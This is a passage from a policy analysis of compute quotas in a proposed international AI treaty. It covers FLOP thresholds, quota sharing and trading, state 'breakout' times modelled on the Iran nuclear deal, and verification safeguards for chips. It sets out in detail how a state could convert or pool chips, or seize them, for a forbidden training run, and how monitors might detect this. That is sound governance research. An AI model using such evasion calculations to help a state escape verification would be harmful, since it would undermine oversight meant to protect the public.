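The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rather limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training it. Developers can estimate training FLOP in advance, and outsiders can check the estimate by monitoring the chips. The institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that training compute tracks cost and, roughly, capability.

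The ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. Training at the limit would have cost about a million dollars. MIRI chose a figure below the frontier because better algorithms will let developers do more with the same compute by the time a treaty takes effect. The lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements to existing models. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, many of them free to download, and a treaty can't take those copies back.

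The lower threshold and the 16-chip rule complement each other. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Someone with a legal, undeclared cluster could therefore do small training runs, but a forbidden run would take impractically long. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

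MIRI calls the ban a gamble that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is too little to create a superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the treaty starts. It also concedes that inspectors probably couldn't find every 16-chip cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten support this doubt, judging that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling equipment. MIRI chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find, so the figure is a compromise between how fast the chips can train and what inspectors can detect. Chips supplied under a quota are easier to find, at least at first, because the supplier knows where it delivered them.

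### Guaranteed shares of a fixed total

Suppose a treaty caps the world's compute at 100 units, of which the leading states hold 90. If it also guarantees the other states 20% of the total, the leaders must come down from 90 units to 80. If they refuse to give up any, the total has to rise until 90 units make up only 80% of it:

total = compute the leaders keep ÷ (1 − share promised to others) = 90 ÷ 0.8 = 112.5.

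If the leaders keep their 90 units, the others need 22.5 units to hold 20% of the total. They have 10, so they need 12.5 new units. A transfer from the leaders would take only 10, because it wouldn't raise the total as new chips do. With the new chips the total would be 112.5 units, so a treaty can't cap the total at 100, leave the leaders with 90 and still give the others 20%.

According to Epoch AI's customs-based figures, the United States and China have 82% of the world's compute and everyone else has 18%. If the current total is 100 units, promising the others 20% would require the two leaders to give up only 2 units, or the total to rise to 102.5 with all the added compute going to the others. Promising 30% would require the leaders to drop to 70 units, or the total to rise to 117. The 18% is also unevenly spread, with much of it in countries such as the Gulf states and EU members.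 The others as a group could therefore reach 20% while the imagined state received nothing, so each state needs its own guarantee.

The leaders could meet these guarantees without dismantling any chips. If chips last five years and wear out evenly, the world would replace 20 of its 100 units each year. In the first example, 18 of the worn-out units would belong to the leaders and 2 to the other states. Sending 12 of the new units to the other states and 8 to the leaders would bring the two groups to 20 and 80 within a year. If the compute were a hosted reserve, the other states' new chips could stay in the leaders' data centres, as long as those states had the right to use them.

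The United States and China would still have to settle how much each gives up. If they cut their combined 82 units to 70, a proportional cut would take about 10.5 units from the United States and 1.5 from China. If the United States supplied all 12, its lead over China would shrink from 7.2:1 to 6:1. The promise to third countries would then change the balance between the two rivals, whose agreement the treaty depends on.

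Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties in which leading powers accepted cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each phased out more than 4,000 warheads. But those powers gave up weapons, whereas the owners of AI chips would lose income from commercial customers. Letting the total grow would be easier politically, but it would weaken the protection the cap was meant to provide.

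### What a training cap leaves out

A cap on training limits the compute used to make a model, but not the compute used to run it. Running a model with more compute can produce better answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem on each attempt, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. This takes about 20 times as much compute as one attempt, without any further training. A model can also do better by reasoning for longer before it answers.

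Under MIRI's draft, none of this would count as training, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Existing law has the same gap. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but attaches none to the compute used afterwards. Ansari suggests that extra inference might let a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP match one that would otherwise need 10<sup>26</sup>. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they were right, a model that just complied with MIRI's ban could perform like one trained with a hundred times the compute the ban allows.

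*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against relying on training compute alone, partly because developers are shifting compute to inference. One possible correction appears in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), which proposes a rough measure of capability that counts both:

capability score = *a* × log(training FLOP) + *b* × log(inference FLOP).

If *a* and *b* were equal, a hundred times more inference would make up for a hundred times less training. The right weights probably vary by task. Repeated attempts help a lot when a test can identify the correct answer, but much less when nobody can tell which of 20 medical summaries is best. A treaty body would therefore have trouble choosing one pair of weights for every task.

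Under an inference-only quota, a ban on training doesn't set a fixed limit on what the state's AI can do, because the quota limits the total amount of inference but not how much of it goes into one task. If the imagined state shares its 10,000 chips among 25 million people, each gets a little help from the model. If officials suspend the public service and use all the chips on one military research problem, they can get much more out of the same model.

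A separate speed limit could restrict that concentration if it were low enough. Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s is five times the peak speed of the whole quota, so it would have no effect on the imagined state. The limit of 10<sup>19</sup> in *A Narrow Path* would stop the state from using much more than half its chips as one system.

It also matters which models a state can run with its quota. Scher and colleagues leave inference largely unrestricted because they thought the models of August 2025 could not do much to bring superintelligence closer. They accept that a more dangerous model would require controls on inference too, and that these would be more intrusive and might not work. Models have improved considerably since then. A right to use recent models would make a quota more valuable to the state, because newer models do more with each chip, but it would weaken the case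 for leaving inference unrestricted.

### Selling, leasing, saving and pooling

A state that can't use its whole quota might want to trade some of it. Researchers have considered compute trading mainly for companies, with carbon markets as their model. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs. The World Economic Forum published the article in February 2026 as the author's own view. Developers would need permits for these runs and could trade them. A developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits than one with weak safeguards for the same run.

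If the multiplier for a safe developer is 0.8, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs permits for only 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The lower requirement rewards safety but loosens the cap. If every developer earned the same multiplier, permits for 100 units would allow 125 units of training. A regulator that wanted a firm limit on compute would have to issue fewer permits as safeguards improved.

Christoph would auction permits and spend some of the revenue on AI infrastructure and auditing in poorer countries. A compute bargain could fund its quotas the same way, with money from the companies that still train frontier models. But the revenue would be hard to predict. Christoph notes that the EU's carbon market issued too many permits at first and that their price crashed. Quotas that depended on auctions would therefore need another source of money for years when the auctions raised too little.

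*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, January 2026) describes a system for companies that covers only inference. A regulator gives each company free allowances for the power it uses to run AI, based on how much computing the company does and an efficiency benchmark. Efficient companies can sell their leftover allowances or save them for later years.

Their mathematical model explains why trading would reduce use. A company gets better results from more computation, *x*, but with diminishing returns, and pays a cost *a* for each unit. Without trading, its best choice is

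*x* = (*k* ÷ *a*)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>,

where *k* describes how quickly results improve with computation. If the company can also sell unused computation at a price *b*, each unit it uses costs it a sale, and its best choice becomes

*x* = (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>.

With *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, use falls from 10 units to about 3. Neither formula includes the number of allowances the company receives, so a more generous allocation changes only how many it sells or buys.

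Part of this result carries over to states. A government that could sell idle computing hours would have a reason not to use them on pointless jobs. But if it behaved as the model predicts, it would also sell any increase in its quota instead of giving its hospitals more computing power. A freely saleable quota is close to a gift of cash, which may be welcome but does little for a supplier who wants better public services.

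Several other features of the system fit states badly:

- The regulator bases allowances on past computing, so a state that had used more would receive more, and the leaders would keep their lead.
- The allowances are in units of power. A state with more efficient chips could do more computing with the same allowance, so the system wouldn't hold its computing power below a fixed level.
- A regulator can fine a company that exceeds its allowance, but there is no comparable authority over the United States or China.
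- Bornstein and Bedi analyse a single year with a fixed price and leave saving out of the model, so their result can't show what would happen if states hoarded allowances.

Another, more basic difference between carbon and compute is that it matters a great deal who buys compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever somebody emits it, so regulators needn't worry about who buys a permit. But if a hundred states each sold 1,000 chips to the same buyer, that buyer would have a cluster of 100,000 chips, even though total compute would stay the same.

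For this reason, leasing hours is safer than selling the quota. The state could let a neighbour's hospitals use its idle chips for a few months and then take them back. In a hosted reserve, the operator could check that the tenant was another member state and ran only permitted jobs. A permanent sale should require the supplier's consent, since a government short of money might sell compute that its successors would need.

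Saving unused quota is difficult because computing time can't be stored. A state that saved half its quota for a year would have 43.8 million chip-hours to its credit, and to use them within a month it would need another 60,000 chips, which the supplier would have to take from other customers. Saved hours could therefore turn a modest quota into a large cluster for a short time. An agreement could allow saving but limit how many chips a state may use at once, for example to 20% above its normal number.

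Twenty small states with 500 chips each could pool them to train a medical model that none of them could train quickly alone. MIRI's draft would treat the pooled chips as one cluster, even across borders, and the cap on each training run would apply to the joint project. The parties should require states to declare a pool before it starts, because pooling could also help them prepare a forbidden run.

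### If the parties tighten the cap

The parties may later want to lower the cap, mainly because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. MIRI's draft allows the head of the treaty's technical body to change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council, initially just the United States and China, approves it. A state that had planned around a quota would therefore have no say at first. The treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023 would have given it one, by having all members meet every year to review the limit.

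Lowering the cap on training runs would not change the size of a state's quota, but it would restrict how the state could use it. If the ban's threshold fell from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the imagined state would still have its 10,000 H100-equivalents, but training the full-size version of RETFound could become illegal. To protect particular projects, a state would need the treaty to exempt them by name or to let runs that officials have already approved go ahead.

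When the parties cut the total, the wording of the quota determines who loses computing power. In the table, the other states start with 20 units and the leaders with 80.

| How the treaty defines the quota | If the total falls from 100 to 60 | If the total rises from 100 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | Others 20, leaders 40 | Others 20, leaders 130 |
| 20% of the total | Others 12, leaders 48 | Others 30, leaders 120 |
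| 20% of the total, but at least 15 units | Others 15, leaders 45 | Others 30, leaders 120 |

A quota set as a fixed amount of compute protects public services when the cap tightens. If the imagined state's quota shrank with the total, a 40% cut would reduce it from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 6,000, well short of the 9,000 or so that its chatbot users might need at busy times. But under fixed quotas, the leaders would lose half their compute to cut the world's by 40%. Because they also control the decision, they might refuse to tighten the cap even when the danger justified it. A quota set as a share of the total spreads the loss evenly and gives the leaders less reason to object.

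Combining a share with a minimum is a reasonable compromise. The minimum could cover hospitals, emergency services and other essential uses, while the rest of the quota rose and fell with the world total. The parties would have to keep the combined minimums well below the lowest total they could imagine needing to impose. If they guaranteed 15 units and later had to cut the world total to 15, the leading states would have to switch off all their computing power, and no state would expect them to keep that promise.

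## Could a state use its quota to break out?

A guaranteed minimum keeps a state's hospitals running when the world total falls, but it also ensures the state always has chips it could misuse. The state's breakout time is the time from its government's decision to break the agreement to the completion of a forbidden training run. The other parties have to notice the run and stop it within that time.

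### The Iran nuclear deal

Diplomats have already built one agreement around breakout time. In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme. Before the deal, Iran needed two to three months to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon. The limits would raise that to at least a year for the first decade, according to the White House's *JCPOA What You Need to Know*.

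Iran makes this material in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope uranium-235. One bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90%. Breakout time depends on how fast the centrifuges can enrich uranium and how much of the enrichment Iran has already done. The deal limited both, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* explains. Iran could run 5,060 centrifuges instead of about 10,200, and had to store the surplus machines and their piping under seal. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of this uranium, about a quarter of the starting material for one bomb.

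The Iran nuclear deal's limits resulted in a one-year breakout time, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, although the deal's text does not mention that figure. Negotiators of a compute agreement could likewise choose a breakout time and calculate how many chips it allows.

The nuclear figure covers only the time needed to make the material for a weapon. In May 2025 American military intelligence thought Iran could do this in "probably less than one week", the Congressional Research Service reports. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that before the war that June, American agencies expected a finished weapon to take nine months. The delay after a breakout is shorter for AI. A government would want to test a new model and adapt it to its purpose,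 but the chips that trained the model could start running it the day training ends.

The comparison also fails because physics determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that amount falls as algorithms improve. Cutting the number of machines is also more disruptive in AI. O'Keefe points out that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does. Iran could put thousands of centrifuges in storage without disrupting public services, but a state that stored most of its chips would lose services that people use every day.

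Limits on equipment do not remove the knowledge a state has already gained, in nuclear technology or in AI. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran expanded its programme. American officials later judged that returning to the old limits would no longer restore a breakout time of a full year, because Iran had learned from running more advanced centrifuges. A state that trains permitted AI models also gains experience, which its engineers keep even if the state loses its chips.

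### How long a forbidden run would take

For a training run,

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation).

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. If it averages 40% of its 16-bit peak, one chip performs 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day. At that rate, 10,000 chips perform 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day and complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days.

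| H100s | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 146 days |

The last column is a rough estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the leading training run of 2025 and gives its cost, excluding staff, as $480 million, a figure from Epoch AI. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's price of about a million dollars for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, $480 million buys about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The two cost figures may rest on different assumptions, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

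The table may also overstate the times. A developer who used 8-bit numbers at half the chip's peak speed, the rate behind MIRI's figure of two years for 16 chips, would finish every run in the table 2.5 times as fast. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would then take 12 days. On the other hand, the table counts only the final run, and Abecassis and colleagues note that developers usually do several training runs and many experiments for each generation of models. A state could, however, do some of that work in small, legal runs before it broke the agreement.

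The formula can also give the quota for a chosen breakout time. With the table's assumptions, a one-year breakout time like Iran's would allow a state about 80 H100s if the ban started at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, 800 if it started at 10<sup>25</sup>, and 8,000 if it started at 10<sup>26</sup>. The imagined state needs around 9,000 to run chatbots at busy times. Under a low cap, then, no quota can be both large enough to be useful to this state and small enough for a one-year breakout time, so the other parties would have to rely on catching a violation early.

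Three days is alarmingly short, but what the state could train in that time also matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone can download either model. A state that broke the agreement for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, using 2025 methods, would probably get a weaker model than the ones it could have downloaded. To match Grok 4, it would have to run all 10,000 chips for four years without being stopped. Short breakout times become dangerous when the state can get more from each FLOP, start from a better model, or use more chips.

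### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, and 10,000 chips could train it in just over three days instead of 29. MIRI has since written that newer data suggest a much faster trend, but it did not give a rate. If the factor were six, then after two years the same chips could train the model in 20 hours.

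An annual average also doesn't show sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, according to the same research. Another advance that large would shorten a 29-day breakout to four days, perhaps without the inspectors knowing anything had changed.

The parties could forbid the research that leads to such inventions, as MIRI's draft does. Plan A would instead let companies study new algorithms if they publish them, while an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. But anyone can read a published method, including a banned one. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique that is sympathetic to the plan overall, warns that a defector could put all the banned techniques to use almost at once. A forgoing state would benefit too, because it could spend years learning methods it is not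 allowed to use and would then need only the chips to use them.

### Starting from a released model

A state can download an open model, whose developer has already done most of the computation, and train it further instead of starting from nothing. The model reduces the computation left to do, much as a stock of partly enriched uranium reduces the enrichment left to do for a bomb. Iran could ship its uranium abroad or dilute it, but nobody can remove every copy of a published model.

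MIRI's draft limits further training of a model to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Ten thousand H100s could do that much in seven hours and ten times as much in three days. How much the training would improve the model depends on the data and the method, so the time saved is harder to calculate than for a new model.

The advantage may also shrink. Abecassis and colleagues write that some open models trail the best closed ones by only three months in certain abilities, but they expect security agencies to oppose the release of more dangerous models. If releases stopped, open models would gradually fall further behind as the frontier advanced, though in a general pause the gap would stay as it was when the pause began.

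### Turning inference chips into training chips

A state that received H100s for inference would already have chips that can train models. The main difference between an inference site and a training site is how the chips are connected. A chatbot's model usually fits on one server or one rack, with fast internal links, and little data needs to pass between servers. In conventional training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must combine their results every few seconds. A site built only for inference might need new switches and cables before it could do this efficiently. Ordering them would take time and might attract attention.

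Reinforcement learning makes the conversion easier. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which separate servers can do. If inference accounted for nine-tenths of the computation, the state could leave 9,000 of its 10,000 chips on ordinary connections and install fast links only between the 1,000 used to adjust the model. The share varies with the method, but a promise to install slow networks protects much less against reinforcement learning than against conventional training. Inspectors would also find reinforcement learning harder to recognise, because most of the servers would be doing the same kind of work as servers that run chatbots.

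Some chips can't be converted. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of the plan by one of its writers, mentions chips with one model's weights permanently built in. A quota of these chips would barely shorten breakout time, but the state could never use them for a newer model.

### Training across several sites and states

Splitting a quota between sites slows a breakout only if the sites can't work together. The state in the earlier example needs 12,000 chips and keeps 4,000 at each of four sites. A single site would need 73 days for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. All four together would need 18 days if they lost no speed, or 37 if slow connections halved their speed. The 4,000 spare chips that protect the state's services against war and power cuts would also shorten its breakout time by a quarter.

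Abecassis and colleagues say developers can already spread some training across data centres in different countries, and cite joint work by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol. They still expect concentrated compute to perform slightly better.

The same techniques would let several states pool their quotas. Ten states with 10,000 chips each could together complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days, while each alone would need 293. An agreement based on each state's separate breakout time would not account for this. But all ten governments would have to break their promises and keep the plan secret. If they had hosted reserves, they would also need the hosts to cooperate or fail to notice.

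Middle powers could also pool their compute openly, and Abecassis and colleagues judge that the combined compute is "likely" to be enough for frontier models in the next few years. As of October 2025, they list 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These numbers come from a database of known clusters, which covers only a small part of the world's chips.

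If pooling them caused no loss of efficiency, 79,000 H100s would need 37 days for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and about six months for a run the size of Grok 4's. That supports the claim that these countries could produce a model near the 2025 frontier, but it doesn't show that they could keep up, since they would also need compute for experiments while American companies moved on to larger runs. Planned capacity is much larger, however. The *Blueprint* expects five European gigafactories with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, 500,000 of them could repeat Grok 4's training in a month. A supplier who promised extra compute to several of these countries would add to what they could already pool.

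### What would slow a state down

The formula assumes the state has people who know how to use the chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most dangerous AI research. According to Abecassis and colleagues, Meta had plenty of compute and data but seems to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. Repeating a published method takes less expertise than inventing one, so a talent shortage would delay a state trying to overtake the leaders much more than one trying to exceed a low cap.

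Data would be a smaller obstacle. Most of the text that developers use is public, but companies usually don't share the material that experts write or label for training. A state could collect material like this in advance, and much of that work would look like an ordinary effort to improve its medical or legal AI.

Building a data centre takes much longer than a run on 10,000 chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. A state starting with no chips would also have to get them past an embargo. Scher and colleagues suggest that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. A quota removes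 these delays, because the supplier has delivered the chips and the state has connected them to the grid before any breakout begins.

Finke uses the construction times to recommend that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement. That would give the other parties time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building. A departing state with 10,000 installed chips would not need to build anything, and could start a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on the day its obligations ended. The supplier would have to use the notice period to recover or disable the chips.

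Withholding spare chips would have little effect on a short run. Even if a fifth of the state's chips failed each year, it would lose less than 2% of them in 29 days. It would lose about 16% over 293 days and most of them over four years. An embargo on parts therefore protects well against an attempt to match the frontier, but not against an attempt to exceed a low cap.

Its own citizens' use of the chips might slow the state down more. If 9,000 of its 10,000 chips were busy with chatbots and hospital work, the government could use only 1,000 without interrupting services, and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 293 days. It could use more chips at night, when demand is low, but the run would still take much longer than 29 days. To break out at full speed, it would have to shut down services that millions of people use, and the other parties would hear about that within hours. An oversized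 quota is riskier than its total suggests, because the government could train on the idle chips without interrupting any services.

As long as the leaders keep developing, the compute needed to match them rises, which protects their lead. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will grow 2.4-fold each year, reaching $6.6 billion in 2028. If the compute in that run grew only as fast as its cost, 10,000 H100s would need four years to match the leading run of 2025 and almost ten to match that of 2026.

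A pause removes that protection, because the frontier stops moving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It has fewer ideas left to copy as it closes the gap, so it would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause. But Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If the follower resumed after a year, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. The inputs are illustrative, but it is plausible that growing compute would shorten the catch-up time, which strengthens the case against quotas that grow automatically. A state with a fixed number of chips would get faster only through better algorithms and experience.

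### What a state could seize

All these times assume that the state controls the chips. That depends on which of the four ownership arrangements the parties choose.

| Arrangement | What the state could seize | What would stand in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the state | The whole quota, in working order | Inspectors, if the agreement provides for them |
| Reserved capacity in a monitored data centre on its soil | The building and every chip in it, including those of other customers | The operator's passwords, remote locks and departing staff |
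| Share of a jointly run facility | Nothing, unless the state is the host; the host could take every member's share | The host's police and the operator |
| Hosted reserve | Nothing physical | The host country and the operator |

If the chips have been delivered to the state, the breakout time in the table starts on the day the state decides to break out. In a monitored data centre, it starts only once the state's engineers have regained control of machines the operator has locked. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how long that would take. The greater benefit of a monitored data centre is that the supplier would know at once what was happening if police entered the foreign company's building.

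A monitored site might also hold far more chips than the quota. If a cloud company reserved 10,000 chips for the state in a data centre of 100,000, the state could seize the site and gain all 100,000, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. The supplier should therefore calculate the breakout time from all the chips in the building.

Hosting the reserve abroad removes this danger from the recipient state but creates a similar one in the host country. If one country hosted twenty reserves of 10,000 chips each, its government would have 200,000 chips within reach, enough for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in 15 days. Many states might choose Switzerland because it is neutral, which would give it one of the larger breakout capabilities in the world.

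To address this problem, Plan A would have the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there against the other for long, so under the plan each is expected to destroy its own if the deal collapses. Few small states have a rival that could threaten their data centres in this way.

A state can also misuse a hosted reserve without seizing anything, by starting a forbidden job through its normal account. The operator could end the job within minutes of discovering it, but the state might already have copied the model's weights. If the operator stopped a 29-day run on day 20, a state with a recent copy could continue on other chips with about two-thirds of the training done.

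### Could the other parties act first?

Nuclear experts use the word *latency* for a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons. Similarly, every useful quota gives a state some latent capacity to train forbidden models, even if the state behaves honestly. Forethought makes this argument most forcefully, though about the much larger stocks in Plan A. It compares compute accumulated during a pause to dry tinder. On its reading of the plan, total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make a later burst of AI-driven progress about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2040, an advance that might have taken a year could then take a day.

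Defenders of Plan A reply that if the deal failed, the parties would lose the added compute and each would keep only an agreed reserve, roughly in proportion to what it had before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50%, so there is a fair chance this arrangement would be needed. In Forethought's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have 45% of the world's compute in 2040, but only 12% of the reserves that would survive a breakdown. A state that had forgone frontier AI would want the compute running its essential services to count towards its reserve.

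Forethought doubts that the parties could detect a violation quickly, destroy the compute before the violator protected it, or bring themselves to give the order. The last doubt is the most serious for Plan A, because the United States and China would each lose their own data centres and much of their economy by acting. It applies much less to a small state with a quota, because the United States would lose almost nothing by cutting off 10,000 chips in one of its own data centres. But patients and office workers who depended on the service would suffer, and the United States might hesitate for their sake if the evidence was unclear.

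Detection is harder to dismiss, because the time available varies so much. The other parties succeed if

time to detect + time to decide and act < breakout time.

The Iran deal let inspectors reach a suspicious undeclared site within 24 days, even if Iran resisted at first. If a state had 10,000 chips, an inspection on day 24 would come just in time to interrupt a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but by then the state could have finished eight runs of 10<sup>24</sup> one after another. In Iran, breakout later became faster than inspection. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, by November 2024 Iran needed a week or less to produce the material for a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency warned that delays to its inspections would make a breakout hard to detect promptly.

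In Gan's model, deterrence requires more intensive monitoring when other countries have less time to respond to a secret advance. With his example values, a country is deterred if inspectors would discover such an advance at an average rate of at least 0.38 ÷ *w* times a month, where *w* is the number of months in which the others can still respond. A 12-month window requires a rate of 0.032, and the two countries would pay for up to 0.056. A 29-day window would require about 0.4, seven times the most they would pay for. Gan's cost assumptions are for two great powers watching each other. Monitoring a few known data centres, where the supplier's own staff may work every day, could cost far less per violation detected. Deterrence is also a weak standard, since at the minimum rate in Gan's example a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

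A state could also break out with chips it has kept secret. The Arms Control Association distinguishes a breakout at declared sites from a "sneakout" at hidden ones, and thought the second more likely in Iran because inspectors watched the declared sites so closely. One member of the Plan A team estimates that a well-run covert Chinese project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute. That would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents based on the March 2026 stock, ten times the imagined state's quota. A quota would therefore add little to the danger from China. But a small state with few chips of its own might have no realistic way to break out except by using its quota, so the supplier would know exactly where to look.

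A state might also value the ability to break out, even without intending to use it, because it could make other states treat it carefully. Iran's experience should discourage this. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly did not prevent major Israeli and American attacks, and the country became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. A government with enough chips for a fast breakout could likewise become a target before it had broken any rule, so it would have its own reason to prefer a quota that did not worry other states.

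For the imagined state, the reply to the latent-capability argument is convincing if most of the 10,000 chips are in a hosted reserve. The state couldn't seize them, and an operator who checked their use every day would have weeks to stop a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and years to stop one that matched Grok 4. The reply is much less convincing if the supplier delivers all the chips and relies on occasional inspections, or if the quota is 100,000. Forethought adds that, for a quota of any size, it is easy to add compute later but hard to take it away from people who have come to rely on it, so a supplier who is unsure should start low.

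However long a breakout would take at signing, better algorithms will keep shortening it. At the rate of algorithmic progress Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10,000 chips 293 days at signing would take them 33 days two years later. Gan warns against fixing a response time on the first day for a similar reason. In his example, inspectors who discovered a secret advance after ten months would be early enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. If the parties plan to review a quota every two years, they should choose a response time that would still be short enough on the last day before the review.

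## Which safeguards could keep a quota to permitted uses?

Ten thousand H100s can finish a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days, so under a low cap a safeguard has to reveal a forbidden run within hours or stop it from starting. The supplier needs to know where the chips are and what they are computing, and to be able to limit or stop them. Operators already use some tools for this, but the most powerful ones still exist only as designs.

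| Safeguard | What it measures or restricts | Who sees the result | Forbidden use it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Serial numbers and locations of chips | Inspectors and the supplier | Moving chips to a hidden site | In use |
| Location checks | How far a chip can be from a trusted server | Whoever runs the server | Moving chips between inspections | Feasible in the near term |
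| Project approval | Who uses the chips, and for which declared job | The operator, an outside monitor and the exporting government | Unapproved users and projects | In use at a few sites |
| Workload records | Data entering and leaving the cluster | An auditor, who sees fingerprints and test results | Undeclared training at a declared site | Designed |
| Connection limits | Data passing between groups of chips | Inspectors, who check the limiting devices | Large training runs on inference chips | Tested in experiments |
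| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Any property of a job that the rules can define | Both sides, who learn only whether the job obeyed the rules | Any job the rules exclude | Designed |
| Renewable licences | Whether a chip may run at all | The issuer of the licences | Continued use after a breach | Designed |

### Counting and locating the chips

An inspector with a register of serial numbers can compare it with the machines in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, notes that governments could start such inspections immediately if inspectors had physical access. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* at random,

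chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 500 of the imagined state's 10,000 chips had disappeared, checking 60 serial numbers would give about a 95% chance of noticing.

Between visits, a remote check can show that a chip is still roughly where it should be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a key built into the hardware, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a four-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The exchange reveals nothing about the chip's work. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a think-tank report, suggests checking delays first and following up odd results with video or an inspection. A chip that is switched off can't reply, so the method doesn't cover shipping or storage.

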